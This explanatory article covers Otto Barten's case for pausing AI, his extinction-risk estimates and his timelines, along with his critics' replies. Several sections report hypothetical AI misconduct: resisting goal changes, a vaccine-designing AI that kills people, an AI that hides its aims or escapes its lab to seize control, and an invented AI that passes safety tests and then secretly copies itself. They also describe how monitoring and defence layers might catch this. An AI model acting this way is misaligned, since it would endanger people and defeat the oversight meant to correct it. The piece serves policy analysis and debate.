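# Otto Barten on AI extinction risk, timelines and pausing AI

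## Who Otto Barten is and his early case for postponing AGI

Otto Barten is a Dutch physicist and former sustainable-energy engineer who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation in Amsterdam, in 2021. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Barten argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that governments should be ready to stop its development. He is concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and about the superintelligence that might follow, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Much of the dispute about these systems concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals or values people want it to.

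Barten has a bachelor's degree in theoretical physics from Groningen and a master's in sustainable energy technology from Delft, according to London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed him in May 2025. In that interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, he described building wind turbines and then working on a start-up that charged electric cars when solar and wind power were plentiful. He was also an activist with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. A lecture by Anders Sandberg, a futurist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first made him think about humanity coming to an end. Smart charging would have needed about ten years to reach scale, and by 2020 he thought AGI might plausibly exist within that time. He thought his work would then be for nothing, because either an AGI would do the job in no time or nobody would be left to need it. He later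 became secretary of the board of the Dutch foundation behind the campaign group PauseAI, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

His public writing on the subject goes back to 30 December 2019, when he posted *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks* (2019) on the online forum LessWrong. He was 33 and introduced himself as a "non-AI person". He thought AGI could quickly become orders of magnitude smarter than humans and, if unaligned, could well lead to extinction. Even alignment did not fully reassure him, because the person setting the goals might choose badly, or someone might remove the safety measures from the code. He considered extinction from AGI much more likely than extinction from climate change, but not certain, because people could still stop AGI development. He wrote that AI safety researchers and start-up founders found the idea of stopping development novel, while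 many people outside the field found it very sensible, at least if all else failed.

In October 2020 he was preparing an application to the Future of Humanity Institute and asked the forum which of three research proposals to submit, in *Help wanted: feedback on research proposals for FHI* (2020). One was an overview of the arguments for and against postponing superintelligence. A month later he posted a version of the case for postponing on the forum.

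### Alignment or delay

Barten's *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, posted on 18 November 2020, applies the precautionary principle to AI. Under this principle, a technology that might do grave and irreversible harm should be held back until the risk is acceptably low. He wrote that humanity can reduce the risk in two ways. One is alignment, in which he included both the technical work and the choice of reasonable values. The other is to postpone AGI until alignment is good enough, which might take "anywhere between soon and never". He argued that humanity should pursue postponement as well as alignment, because nobody knows whether alignment is possible, and even if it is, the solution may come too late.

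Barten wanted to address the call to states because companies and academics have no incentive to hold themselves back. He also expected the prospect of an imposed delay to push companies and universities to invest more in alignment, which would lower the risk even if the delay never came.

Because Barten's formula includes "never", the policy becomes a permanent ban if alignment turns out to be impossible. He did not say in the post how to decide when AGI was safe enough. In the comments he suggested that any existential risk above some threshold, "say 1%", might be too high, so it would hardly matter whether the true figure was 10% or 15%. He wanted a government body to make the estimate, staffed by knowledgeable people with no ties to AI research, on the model of the Dutch environmental planning agency that advises politicians on climate. This approach helps when all the estimates are far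 above the threshold, but much less when experts disagree about which side of it a system falls on. One commenter doubted that anybody would have usable answers by the time governments needed them.

Barten's reasoning also has a gap. He held that postponement "could well be worthwhile" because it would greatly reduce the risk if it worked, and nobody knew how hard it would be. Those premises support finding out how hard it would be, but not yet choosing to postpone.

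### The five counterarguments

Barten wrote the post after discussing the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Kokotajlo disagreed, and Barten credited him with three of the post's five counterarguments: that calling for a delay would alienate AI researchers, that useful regulation would be very hard to pass, and that a delay would make AGI arrive more abruptly when it did come. Barten took the other two from the comments and elsewhere.

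Kokotajlo feared that a campaign for postponement would alienate the AI community from the AI safety community and so reduce the chances of achieving safety. Barten answered that a separate group could do the campaigning, and that it could even campaign against existential risk in general to distance itself further from the safety researchers. He argued that any remaining harm would be smaller than the benefit of pushing companies to fund safety. Kokotajlo told him that this last claim could change his mind if research into people's actual behaviour supported it.

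The organisational half of this reply is strong because Barten could act on it himself, and six months later he founded a group that fits the description. The claim about incentives was a guess. A commenter also pointed out that keeping the two camps apart, while it shields safety researchers from the backlash, makes campaigners more likely to ask for the wrong rules. Barten replied that closeness can make judgement worse. As an engineer, he had seen people judge a technology's downsides less reliably the more closely they were involved with it, and he expected safety researchers to misjudge their own remedies in the same way.

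Barten accepted that regulation would be difficult, but said that exploring the option makes sense if the gain is large and the effort uncertain. One commenter, who had followed such debates since the 1990s, thought "rather difficult" was far too mild and compared the task to inventing time travel. The commenter argued that bargaining among the many bodies within a government weakens rules, and that dozens of governments would then have to adopt compatible versions while suspecting each other of cheating. Restrictions would also push work into secrecy, where fewer outsiders could notice a fatal flaw in a plan, and the developers least worried about risk would tend to move first. Barten answered that no argument had convinced him that postponement was impossible or counterproductive. He did not address the points about secrecy and less cautious developers moving first, which are reasons to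 think postponement would be counterproductive.

Barten left the hardware argument most open. If a law stops AGI research while chips keep getting faster and cheaper, then when the law lapses or someone breaks it, the first AGI will have far more computing power available than it would have had without the delay. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. It could cause a fast takeoff, in which capability rises suddenly instead of gradually and people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Barten first responded that this matters less if the world is already heading for a fast takeoff. He said he really didn't know whether it was, and that the argument "requires more thought".

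After more thought, he narrowed the problem later in the thread, arguing that the overhang does harm only if the postponement ends before the risk is low enough and takeoff would otherwise have been slow. This is an improvement, since a delay that holds until alignment is solved can end with a fast takeoff and still end well. But the first condition still depends on enforcement, because the harmful case is a ban that fails halfway, as his critics predicted. Elsewhere in the thread he suggested finding out by trial and error how well postponement works, since at worst "we would be postponing less". He made this conditional on there being no serious side effects, but the overhang would be one.

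The objection about scarce labour is that people who want to reduce existential risk should work on AI safety, where an hour does more good. Barten answered that most people cannot contribute to safety research. He said they could in theory earn as much as possible and donate, but most won't, and many could argue for postponement instead. He added in the comments that postponement was more neglected than technical safety, which at least had its own institutes, so an hour spent on postponement would probably do more good unless the person was a talented safety researcher.

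He is convincing that the two efforts draw on different people. That doesn't show those people would do any good, and a commenter told him that nothing he had written supported that claim. The commenter also warned that publicity could backfire, because a government that hears AGI might bring decisive power over its rivals has a new reason to build it. The commenter preferred to regulate how developers build AGI, not whether they build it, with subsidies for safety research and monitoring like that in nuclear or medical research. Barten called this a useful path to explore.

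The remaining counterargument was that a delay might restrain only the most careful developers and leave reckless ones to build AGI. Barten proposed a global treaty, or at least one among the states most likely to build AGI, so that the rule would restrain everyone equally. A commenter replied that someone else would always gain, whether a third company when two hold back, a third country when two sign, or a criminal group when every country signs. The commenter added that cheating becomes more rewarding as more parties comply, and easier the longer the delay lasts.

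Barten's response to this is the most developed in the thread. He argued that states that cannot build AGI lose nothing by signing, so a global treaty is roughly equivalent to a deal between the United States and China. Well-funded laboratories working legally were finding AGI very hard, so he doubted that terrorists would manage it easily. He also noted that the same incentive to defect exists in taxes, climate policy and defence against a common enemy, yet countries cooperate on all of these with "varying but nonzero success".

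These are good reasons to think a treaty could start, but weaker reasons to think it could last. A climate agreement still cuts emissions if only half the signatories honour it. If one unaligned AGI is enough to end humanity, an AGI treaty achieves only a delay once anyone successfully cheats. The point about terrorists also depends on AGI staying expensive, which is doubtful over a long delay if hardware keeps improving.

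Kokotajlo has since moved towards slowing down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that he had co-written a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives his view that a verified US–China slowdown is the least bad plan he knows of. In December 2026, his colleague Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's position was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal.

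### "Should we" and "how would we"

Several commenters thought the five counterarguments did not address the main problem, which was how a ban would work in practice. One wrote that nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI, so a government could not stop AGI research without stopping AI research in general. Researchers who thought the rule stupid would move to a country that had not ratified the treaty, or the work would continue in a secret military laboratory.

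Another commenter thought enforcement would require major military powers to give up research that they consider vital to their armed forces, trust one another not to continue in secret, and police a line that nobody has defined. Done badly, this could be "both repressive and ineffective". The nearest precedent the commenter could find was the treatment of illegal biological weapons programmes, but it fitted poorly because biologists have plenty of other work, and germ weapons have no positive use and were never crucial to any country's arsenal. A third commenter noted that states have used assassination, bombing and war to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and expected the same for AI if governments ever took the danger seriously.

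Barten wanted to settle first whether postponement would be a good idea if it could be implemented. His critics argued that the two questions can't be separated, because whether a policy is good depends on what it takes to carry it out. They had the stronger argument, since in 2020 Barten had no definition of the forbidden research and no way of detecting it, which left little to assess. He mentioned having read a lawyer's paper on how such a treaty might work, but he did not explain its mechanism.

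Barten made a stronger case against relying on technical research alone. He wrote that much of engineering, and even more of science, is trial and error, in which people try an idea, "it says boom and then they try something else". That method works because the engineers survive their failures. With AGI, the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again, so Barten thought the usual method was "sure to go wrong" and that some policy intervention was mandatory. His argument explains why a long record of successful engineering gives little reassurance about AGI, though it does not show that alignment is impossible.

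He also wrote that holding this view "feels lonely", and that everyone he had met either had no fear of AI or believed in a technical fix and opposed regulation. The veteran commenter told him that proposals to regulate and delay had been common in the 1990s, when people worried about nanotechnology and AI together. The commenter also suggested that he was looking in the wrong place, since LessWrong leaned strongly against regulation.

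### Awareness first: 2021 and 2022

Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in May 2021. Its public aim was much milder than his post. When it introduced itself that year, it said it would reduce human extinction risks by informing the public debate, and it did not call for a pause. The founders believed that most people had never heard of existential risk and that researchers gave little priority to telling them. They expected wider awareness to bring talent, money, new institutes and political priority, and to make humanity's response more robust. They also considered whether publicity would cause panic or despair, but found no significant sign of this in social media responses to earlier articles in the general press.

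They aimed to increase the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. The foundation funded itself at first and concentrated on newspapers. Barten reported in *Please help us communicate AI xrisk. It could save the world* (2022) that by July 2022, a team equivalent to about three full-time staff had placed four pieces in major newspapers and raised total coverage by more than 25%. Dutch papers had been printing only a handful of such articles a year, so the percentage slightly overstates the achievement. It also doesn't measure whether the articles changed minds, though Barten mentioned a sceptical Dutch opinion writer who had begun to write about the subject.

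The same post shows that Barten himself still wanted more than awareness. He feared that AGI would "by default end humanity", a view he shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued that an aligned AGI would help only if it carried out a "pivotal act", a step that would block every later AGI. Barten agreed that something had to block them, because an unaligned AGI would eventually appear and probably beat the aligned ones by being more efficient. He proposed that governments do this through regulation adopted *before* the first AGI. He thought a deal between the United States and China could be enough, and that it would become achievable once roughly half of both elites and ordinary people sincerely believed that the alternative might be extinction.

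Barten saw the awareness campaign as a route to regulation. "The big problem here is not coordination, but communication", he wrote. His critics in 2020 had told him nearly the opposite, describing states that understand the danger perfectly well but race anyway because each fears the others. Barten argued that persuasion was hard because science fiction had made the subject embarrassing to raise and most AI academics outside the safety field dismissed it. He gave much less reason to think that coordination would follow once persuasion had succeeded.

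The post originally contained a specific proposal for regulation. When a commenter called it drastic and clumsy, Barten agreed and removed it, explaining that it had been "a lower bound of what would likely work" and that nobody yet knew what the rules should look like. The commenter suggested regulating only powerful self-modifying software that lacked safeguards. Barten objected that people could easily get around such a rule, since every researcher and hacker would have to comply, everywhere and forever. Others had made much the same objection to his own plan two years earlier. He did not propose a definite limit until 2023, when he called for a cap at the level of GPT-4.

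## How likely he thinks extinction is, how it would happen, and when

### Probability

Barten does not appear to have published his own overall probability that AI will cause extinction, and his four articles in TIME, from 2023 and 2024, contain none. He came close in May 2025, in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, when he called estimates by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord "probably realistic". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand.

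Ord puts all existential risks together at one in six, according to *Misaligned Catastrophe*, a web page that collects such estimates, so his one in ten for AI is more than half of the total. These figures include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so anyone who accepts one in ten for AI must put the chance of extinction alone lower. But in a 2023 TIME article, Barten presented Ord's numbers as chances of extinction.

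The other figures in his articles also come from other people. In February 2023, Barten and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, cited a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Of the 731 AI researchers who answered, nearly half put the chance of an "extremely negative outcome" from human-level AI at 10% or more. The median answer was lower, and *Misaligned Catastrophe* lists it as 5%. The same page lists 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, Barten's co-author and a computer scientist, and roughly zero for Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief. That July, Barten quoted Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, as saying he had never met anyone in an AI lab who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" by training a next-generation model below 1%. This is one investor's account of private conversations, but the figure applies to each new generation, so a constant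 1% risk would add up to almost 10% over ten generations.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so Ord's one in six is the closer comparison. Most people who attend such a summit already consider the risk serious, but one of them put the probability of extinction alone below 10%. Barten accepts Ord's estimate, which makes him more worried than the typical AI researcher but probably less worried than the typical leader in his own field.

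### From human-level AI to extinction

In July 2023, Barten and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, published *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, Barten's fullest account of how AI could cause extinction. It starts with human-level AI, or AGI, which could do AI research and so improve AI. Each system would help build a better one, in a feedback loop with "no scientifically established limits". This process, called an intelligence explosion, might end in a superintelligence that outsmarts people as people often outsmart insects.

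A superintelligence could probably achieve whatever goal it had. People would supply the goal at first, but they might be malicious or careless, and training or deployment might corrupt it. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that researchers had already observed such corruption on a small scale, in models that learn from a limited set of examples and then pursue the wrong goal in the real world. The AI would pursue its goal even if it conflicted with human interests. It might wipe people out as a side effect, just as people have wiped out many animal species by producing food or growing their economies.

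In their article five months earlier, Barten and Yampolskiy had given a reason why nobody could simply correct the goal. An AI pursuing a goal can be expected to resist any attempt to change it, because it would no longer achieve the original goal after the change. Almost any goal also becomes easier to reach with more resources and intelligence, so very different AIs might all start by acquiring both. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Barten and Yampolskiy imagined an AI asked to make a universal vaccine for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. The virus mutates inside people, so the AI concludes that fewer people would make the job easier, and it designs a vaccine that reduces fertility or kills.

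The July article suggests ways a superintelligence could act on the physical world. It could hack much of the internet and use the hardware connected to it. It could also combine persuasive stories with hacked social media accounts to create a false picture of the world, or earn or steal money and pay people to do what it needed.

The argument depends heavily on the self-improvement step, which has little support. There may be a limit even though nobody has established one. Barten later raised this himself on LessWrong, commenting as otto.barten. He noted that AI needs algorithms, computing power and data, and that self-improvement works only on the algorithms, so progress might stop far below superintelligence. He also offered a second counterargument, that intelligence needs a society behind it to become powerful, and society will only help an AI that shares its aims. He thought this applied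 less if a few people in a laboratory or government were helping the AI. Both points weaken the claim that human-level AI leads naturally to something unbeatable, though neither rules out a dangerous AI.

### The chess objection

Barten and Meindertsma compared a contest with a superintelligence to a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Nobody can predict Carlsen's moves, but "we can predict the outcome: we lose". When Barten reposted the article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a commenter objected that the cleverer side can lose if it starts from a bad position. The commenter said they could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it played without its queen, and would lose a cage fight to an angry bear despite having a PhD. They added that people know Carlsen wins fair games from his long record, and that no such record exists for wars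 between humans and AIs. They thought an AI victory unlikely but not absurd, and wanted an argument for it that didn't rest on an analogy.

One reply was that an AI has taken in nearly all the world's information, which gives it a large strategic advantage on top of its intelligence. It would also think so fast that people would be like plants or rocks to it. Another was to ask what could count as proof, short of an actual catastrophe.

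The objection defeats the analogy, because Carlsen and his opponent start with the same pieces, whereas people start out owning the power stations, factories and weapons. The replies name real advantages, but speed and knowledge matter only where an AI can act on them, and nobody in the exchange compared them with the resources people control. Demanding proof asks too much, since nobody can run the experiment safely, but we can still examine how an AI might get from a weak position to a strong one. The article's passages on hacking, persuasion and money are a start on that, and they support its case better than the chess analogy does.

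### One takeover or many failures

The 2023 argument is about a single overwhelming AI. Other researchers worry more about gradually losing control to many AIs, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the essay's first part, machine learning makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and the damage accumulates slowly. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, come to dominate, and cause sudden breakdowns.

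On 2 February 2024 Barten argued on LessWrong that the two parts together had less than a 0.1% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. This estimate is his own, but it covers only one scenario. He assumed that each AI would be far too weak to take over alone and would run only a small part of the world, probably under 1%. The AIs would have different goals, and companies and governments would introduce them years apart. Failures would therefore happen separately and in different directions, leaving time for lawsuits and new rules. He also argued that extinction is a very high bar, since isolated tribes in the Amazon do not depend on technology that might break. A collapse would count as existential only if it were permanent, and humanity recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years.

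One commenter put the chance at around 90%, arguing that powerful systems that change the world without caring about people will generally kill them, much as people have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to. Another wrote that lawsuits and public outcry would help only at first, because once AIs effectively ran the media and the government, they would decide among themselves matters such as how much oxygen a factory may consume. A third expected AIs to be good at cooperating, because training rewards it.

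The gap between 0.1% and 90% comes largely from people picturing the scenario differently. If every AI is weak, unlike the others and easy to replace, a very low figure follows almost automatically. The commenters were picturing AIs already stronger than people. Barten accepted that most readers understood Christiano this way, and that such AIs, all working together, could cause extinction. He still thought it unlikely because rival AIs would check each other. For example, if an AI chief executive let a factory use up too much oxygen, an AI journalist would have good reason to report it. But he was now less confident about naming an upper limit, and so soon backed away from his only published figure.

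In the same thread he revised the side-effect argument. He thought extinction as a side effect was likely if a superintelligence overwhelmed people at once. But he now expected capabilities to grow more gradually, which made a deliberate conflict more likely, because people would be strong enough to get in the way. Loggers may destroy a forest without thinking about the orangutans, but they shoot an orangutan that attacks their camp. He still thought the most likely existential risk was a takeover by a single very capable AI, followed by a coordinated takeover by several AIs. He considered Christiano's scenario much less likely than either.

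### Whether a friendly AI could stop a hostile one

If a takeover means a conflict, people might win it with AI of their own. Barten and Sammy Martin examined this possibility in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* in July 2025. They considered takeover-level AI, which could seize control of the world if it, or whoever directs it, tried. In their scenario, one such AI attacks and another, which reliably does what its controllers intend, defends.

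Barten and Martin described two forms of attack. In the slower one, an AI hides its aims while becoming part of the economy and perhaps the armed forces, gains control of factories and robots, and then strikes, for example with a tailored biological weapon. In the faster one, which they call a "blitz", the AI attacks from inside the laboratory or soon after escaping. It might be superhuman only at something like hacking, with roughly human-level planning. It would use cyberattacks, blackmail and known pathogens to create chaos, and then try to gather resources. They argued that an AI might attack early, rather than wait for better odds as a careful one would, because it expects its developers to delete it, wants something short of world control, or overestimates its chances.

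The proposed defence has three parts. The first guards particular targets through cybersecurity, surveillance for new pathogens, safeguards against disinformation, and protection of power grids and data centres. The second keeps AI systems under control by checking them for hidden goals, monitoring them in use and agreeing on international rules. The third helps people decide faster and better in a crisis. No part needs to be perfect, because if three independent defences each miss one attack in five, only one in 125 gets past all three.

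That calculation fails if the attacker can avoid most of the defences. Barten and Martin state this as a "single domain theorem": if the attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the other defences don't matter. This is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether such a domain exists. They named an extremely deadly engineered pathogen as a plausible case. Their estimates, which they called speculative, were that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity. They were unsure about persuasion and physical defence.

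The law also handicaps a defensive AI. Its owners are liable for what it does, so it cannot break into other people's servers to remove a hostile AI, while the hostile AI can break into anything. An AI acting as a police force could intervene only after a crime and inside its own country. An AI acting as an army could go further but might start a war. The defender has legal access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities. A government could also relax the rules, though Barten and Martin warned that the new powers might threaten citizens.

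They illustrated the defence with an invented AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself across a logistics network. Monitoring systems detect odd traffic and computing use, and people isolate the AI in time. The story shows how the layers fit together, but it is no evidence that the layers would work, because the writers chose to have the AI leave traces. They concluded that the balance "remains uncertain", so an existential threat might persist even after researchers had solved alignment.

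This is a weaker verdict than "we lose", but it concerns a different scenario. In 2023 Barten imagined people facing a superintelligence alone, while in 2025 he gave them an equally capable ally and still could not say who would win. The later result may be more useful for his wider case because it is also relevant to people who expect alignment to succeed.

Barten returned to defence on 5 November 2025 with a post on hardening society against AI takeover, which he thought difficult but worth trying. In May 2024 he had written in *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* that AI was already better than people at persuasion, and that there was "no known defense" against this. The 2025 post discusses a possible defence, in which several people guard a password in series, so that an AI has to persuade all of them. If it had an even chance with each of ten guards, and their decisions were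 independent, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Barten was not sure that the method would work, but said he would be excited if it did. It is doubtful that the guards' decisions would be independent, because an argument that persuades one may persuade the next. Barten saw implementation as perhaps the biggest problem for hardening in general.

### An obedient AI in a few hands

Barten would worry even about an AI that followed its instructions exactly, because so few people would be giving them. In July 2023 he and Meindertsma warned of a superintelligence that could impose the wishes of "a handful of CEOs" on the whole world. In May 2024 Barten wrote that such power in the hands of very few politicians or chief executives would be a direct danger to everyone else.

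In later forum comments, he specified that he worried less about a coup than about everyone whom the AI's controllers do not represent. That would be almost everybody if a technology executive controlled the AI, and everybody outside the country if a government did, even with its democracy intact. Barten thought an American agency that built such an AI would probably hand it to the elected government, and noted that Oppenheimer did not take over either. But more than 95% of the world's people are not American and would have no say in what followed. Because control could be total and permanent, he saw a serious risk that people outside the leading country would eventually not survive. As evidence, he cited how little empathy people now have for those in starving or war-torn countries.

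That evidence only weakly supports a claim about survival, because poor countries' populations have grown despite rich countries' neglect. Barten's point is stronger as a claim about lost protection, since today's powerful states need foreign workers, markets and allies, and a state with a takeover-level AI might need none of them. He found only United Nations control potentially acceptable, and called it "a Baruch plan for AGI", after the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international authority.

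### When

Barten later said that in 2020 he thought AGI might plausibly exist within about ten years. His public statements since 2020 rarely include a date. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft's Bing chatbot startled reporters by threatening users, Barten and Yampolskiy wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine "may not be as far off as you think". In July, Barten and Meindertsma went further, writing that AI "may be getting close to human level already".

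Half a year later he sounded calmer. In the February 2024 discussion of Christiano's scenario, he wrote that he thought people were "still relatively far from AGI", and that an AI with long-term planning and an understanding of its own situation could still take a long time to develop. That May he wrote in TIME that many people in the leading laboratories believed AGI could arrive before the end of the decade, but he himself said that scientific progress is fundamentally difficult to predict.

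His most direct forecast came in November 2024, when he wrote in *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* that the money and effort going into AI would "likely" lead to AGI, "perhaps within just a few years". In the same article he cautioned that finding the missing pieces may still take a long time, and judged that all AI at the time was far below the level at which people might lose control. These views are consistent because he did not expect steady progress. Another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training. A long wait could therefore end with almost no warning, and he wanted rules in place beforehand.

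In May 2025 he described himself as "quite uncertain about timelines". That month, in writing about talks between the United States and China, he said other people's estimates ranged from two or three years, among some technology executives and academics, to a decade, among sceptics. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave 2033 as their median date for an even chance of AGI, but the survey used a demanding definition of AGI, the ability to automate more than 90% of jobs, including manual ones.

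Barten's view has changed less than his changes in wording suggest. The ten years he had in mind in 2020 and the decade he mentioned in 2024 both end in 2030. In between, he became more alarmed in 2023, less so in early 2024, and then more alarmed again. He nearly always wrote "may" or "perhaps", so later events can do little to prove him right or wrong.

More recently he has turned from the date of AGI to the capabilities an AI would need for a takeover. On 22 January 2026 Barten announced TakeOverBench, a website that collects AI models' scores on existing tests of dangerous capabilities and links them to takeover scenarios. A score is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly. When a user asked whether 100% would mean a takeover, Barten answered that it would not, because nobody knows the exact level at which takeover becomes possible. He considered the level of human experts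 a relevant boundary, but said that researchers had hardly analysed takeover scenarios scientifically and would have to do so before anyone could set red lines for particular tests. His own blitz scenario makes that analysis more urgent, because if an AI that is superhuman only at hacking could attempt a takeover, the danger might begin before AGI arrives.

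## The 2023 call for an immediate pause, and its ties to PauseAI and the FLI letter

In 2020 Barten could not say which AI research governments should forbid. By July 2023 he thought they should forbid training any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March. An open letter had proposed the same limit four months earlier.

### The FLI letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use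 the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, but gave no number.

Barten probably signed the FLI letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the names from March 2023, has "Otto Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, Director" at number 508, which fits what he was writing at the time. The entry could still be false, because the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names before it improved its checks. The copy also has visible errors, such as two people with the same biography as a retired senator. Barten does not appear to have confirmed his signature in public.

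In a comment on the EA Forum, where he posts as Otto, Barten hoped that one article would signal that "pausing the development of the largest AI-models is good". The archive of his comments doesn't show their dates or the threads they answered. But one comment says he left his energy work about two years earlier to found the Observatory, which suggests he wrote it in the spring of 2023.

In these comments, Barten mostly asked for help. He thought a pause might really happen, but that "basically one paper" existed on how to regulate one. He called this "a really bad situation" and asked technical and policy researchers to fix it publicly and soon. He wanted them to examine controls on hardware, on data, and on research and software, then campaign for the best proposal, first in the United States and then internationally. He suspected many people dismissed a pause because they assumed no practical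 rule could be robust enough, and as far as he knew, nobody had properly investigated that assumption. Critics had asked him in 2020 how a ban would work. He now treated this as the most urgent open question but still had no answer of his own.

### A cap at the level of GPT-4

On 20 July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma published their proposal in TIME. Governments would prohibit training any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators would judge a model's likely capabilities in advance from the amount of computation its training required, and would adjust the limit over time as algorithms became more efficient. Barten and Meindertsma considered enforcement realistic because only large AI companies and data centres could train such models.

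The leading laboratories were in the United States and the United Kingdom, so those two countries could act first, through national law at very short notice. They would then need a treaty to deal with competition between countries, and an international AI agency would help. Barten and Meindertsma suggested signing the treaty at the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for that autumn, and thought leaving China out might be unwise. In the longer term they wanted hardware regulation. New consumer devices would be unable to take part in large-scale training, and authorities would closely monitor all the hardware that could. They wrote that research on hardware regulation had to grow rapidly before anyone could implement it.

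Development could continue only once regulators were convinced that training and deploying a given model would not risk an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover. Regulators would also have to consider indirect effects, such as whether the model made open-source development, which is hard to control, easier. For a model that did carry those risks, researchers would first have to solve the technical alignment problem "decisively", and society would have to deal with conflicting human values, unforeseen side effects and "many more" issues.

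Barten and Meindertsma openly called for a pause with no end date, which might last until people had solved several problems that nobody knew how to solve. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked for *at least* six months, so it set no firm end date either. In a LessWrong discussion of the letter, one reader declined to sign partly because he did not believe any protocol could prove future AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Another replied that someone with that view could read the letter as support for an indefinite pause. Still, most of the public heard "six months", and FLI relied on the short duration when it defended the idea.

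Outside figures illustrate how sharply the limit must fall to offset better algorithms. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a cap starting at 2×10²⁵ operations would have to halve three times in two years, to 2.5×10²⁴, to keep capability constant.

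Ho and colleagues were unsure of the rate and gave a range of five to fourteen months, which would put the two-year cap between about 7×10²³ and 6×10²⁴. Newer work casts doubt on using a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the past gain came from a change whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly. A regulator might therefore need a different correction for each scale.

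If the eight-month rate did hold for ten years, the cap would fall to about 6×10²⁰ operations. One high-end graphics card, running at 10¹⁴ operations a second, could perform that many in about ten weeks. The proposal is fairly easy to enforce at first, when only a handful of companies can break the rule, but becomes harder to enforce every year. Its success therefore depends heavily on the hardware controls, which Barten and Meindertsma left for the longer term.

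### Why he would not rely on alignment

The AI laboratories' alternative to a pause was to keep building AI and align it. Barten and Meindertsma first objected that nobody knew how to align it. They argued that developers could not reliably make even existing neural networks do what anyone wanted, and that OpenAI itself called the problem an "open research question".

They also doubted that people could agree on what to align an AI to. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, may want something completely different from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. Democracy is the best method people have found for combining such preferences, but it was unclear whether national political systems could control a superintelligence. Even if an AI acted on values that everyone shared, it might cause terrible side effects that nobody had foreseen, just as the inventors of the steam engine did not foresee climate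 change.

They argued that competition between laboratories made all of this worse. OpenAI had tested and adjusted GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it with a detailed safety report. Google then rushed out its rival PaLM 2 within months without mentioning similar tests, and open-source developers were matching ChatGPT with no safety analysis. The argument about incentives is sound, but these examples are weak evidence for it, since a company can run tests without mentioning them.

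On 24 August 2023, in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Barten returned to a point he had made in 2022: one aligned AI does not stop somebody else from building an unaligned one. Even a complete solution to alignment would therefore not make people safe. He saw three ways to close this gap:

- The first aligned superintelligence carries out Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", for example by disabling the world's AI chips.
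- Aligned AIs defend people against unaligned ones indefinitely.
- Governments use regulation to limit access to advanced AI for as long as necessary.

Barten chose regulation because, as far as he could tell, no leading laboratory was planning a pivotal act, and he expected attackers to beat defenders. The laboratories already favoured rules that would keep powerful AI away from reckless users, and he reasoned that a government able to deny it to almost everyone could deny it to everyone. If the government could keep doing so, this would remove the existential risk without any alignment. All three routes looked difficult to him, and he called regulation his "personal bet".

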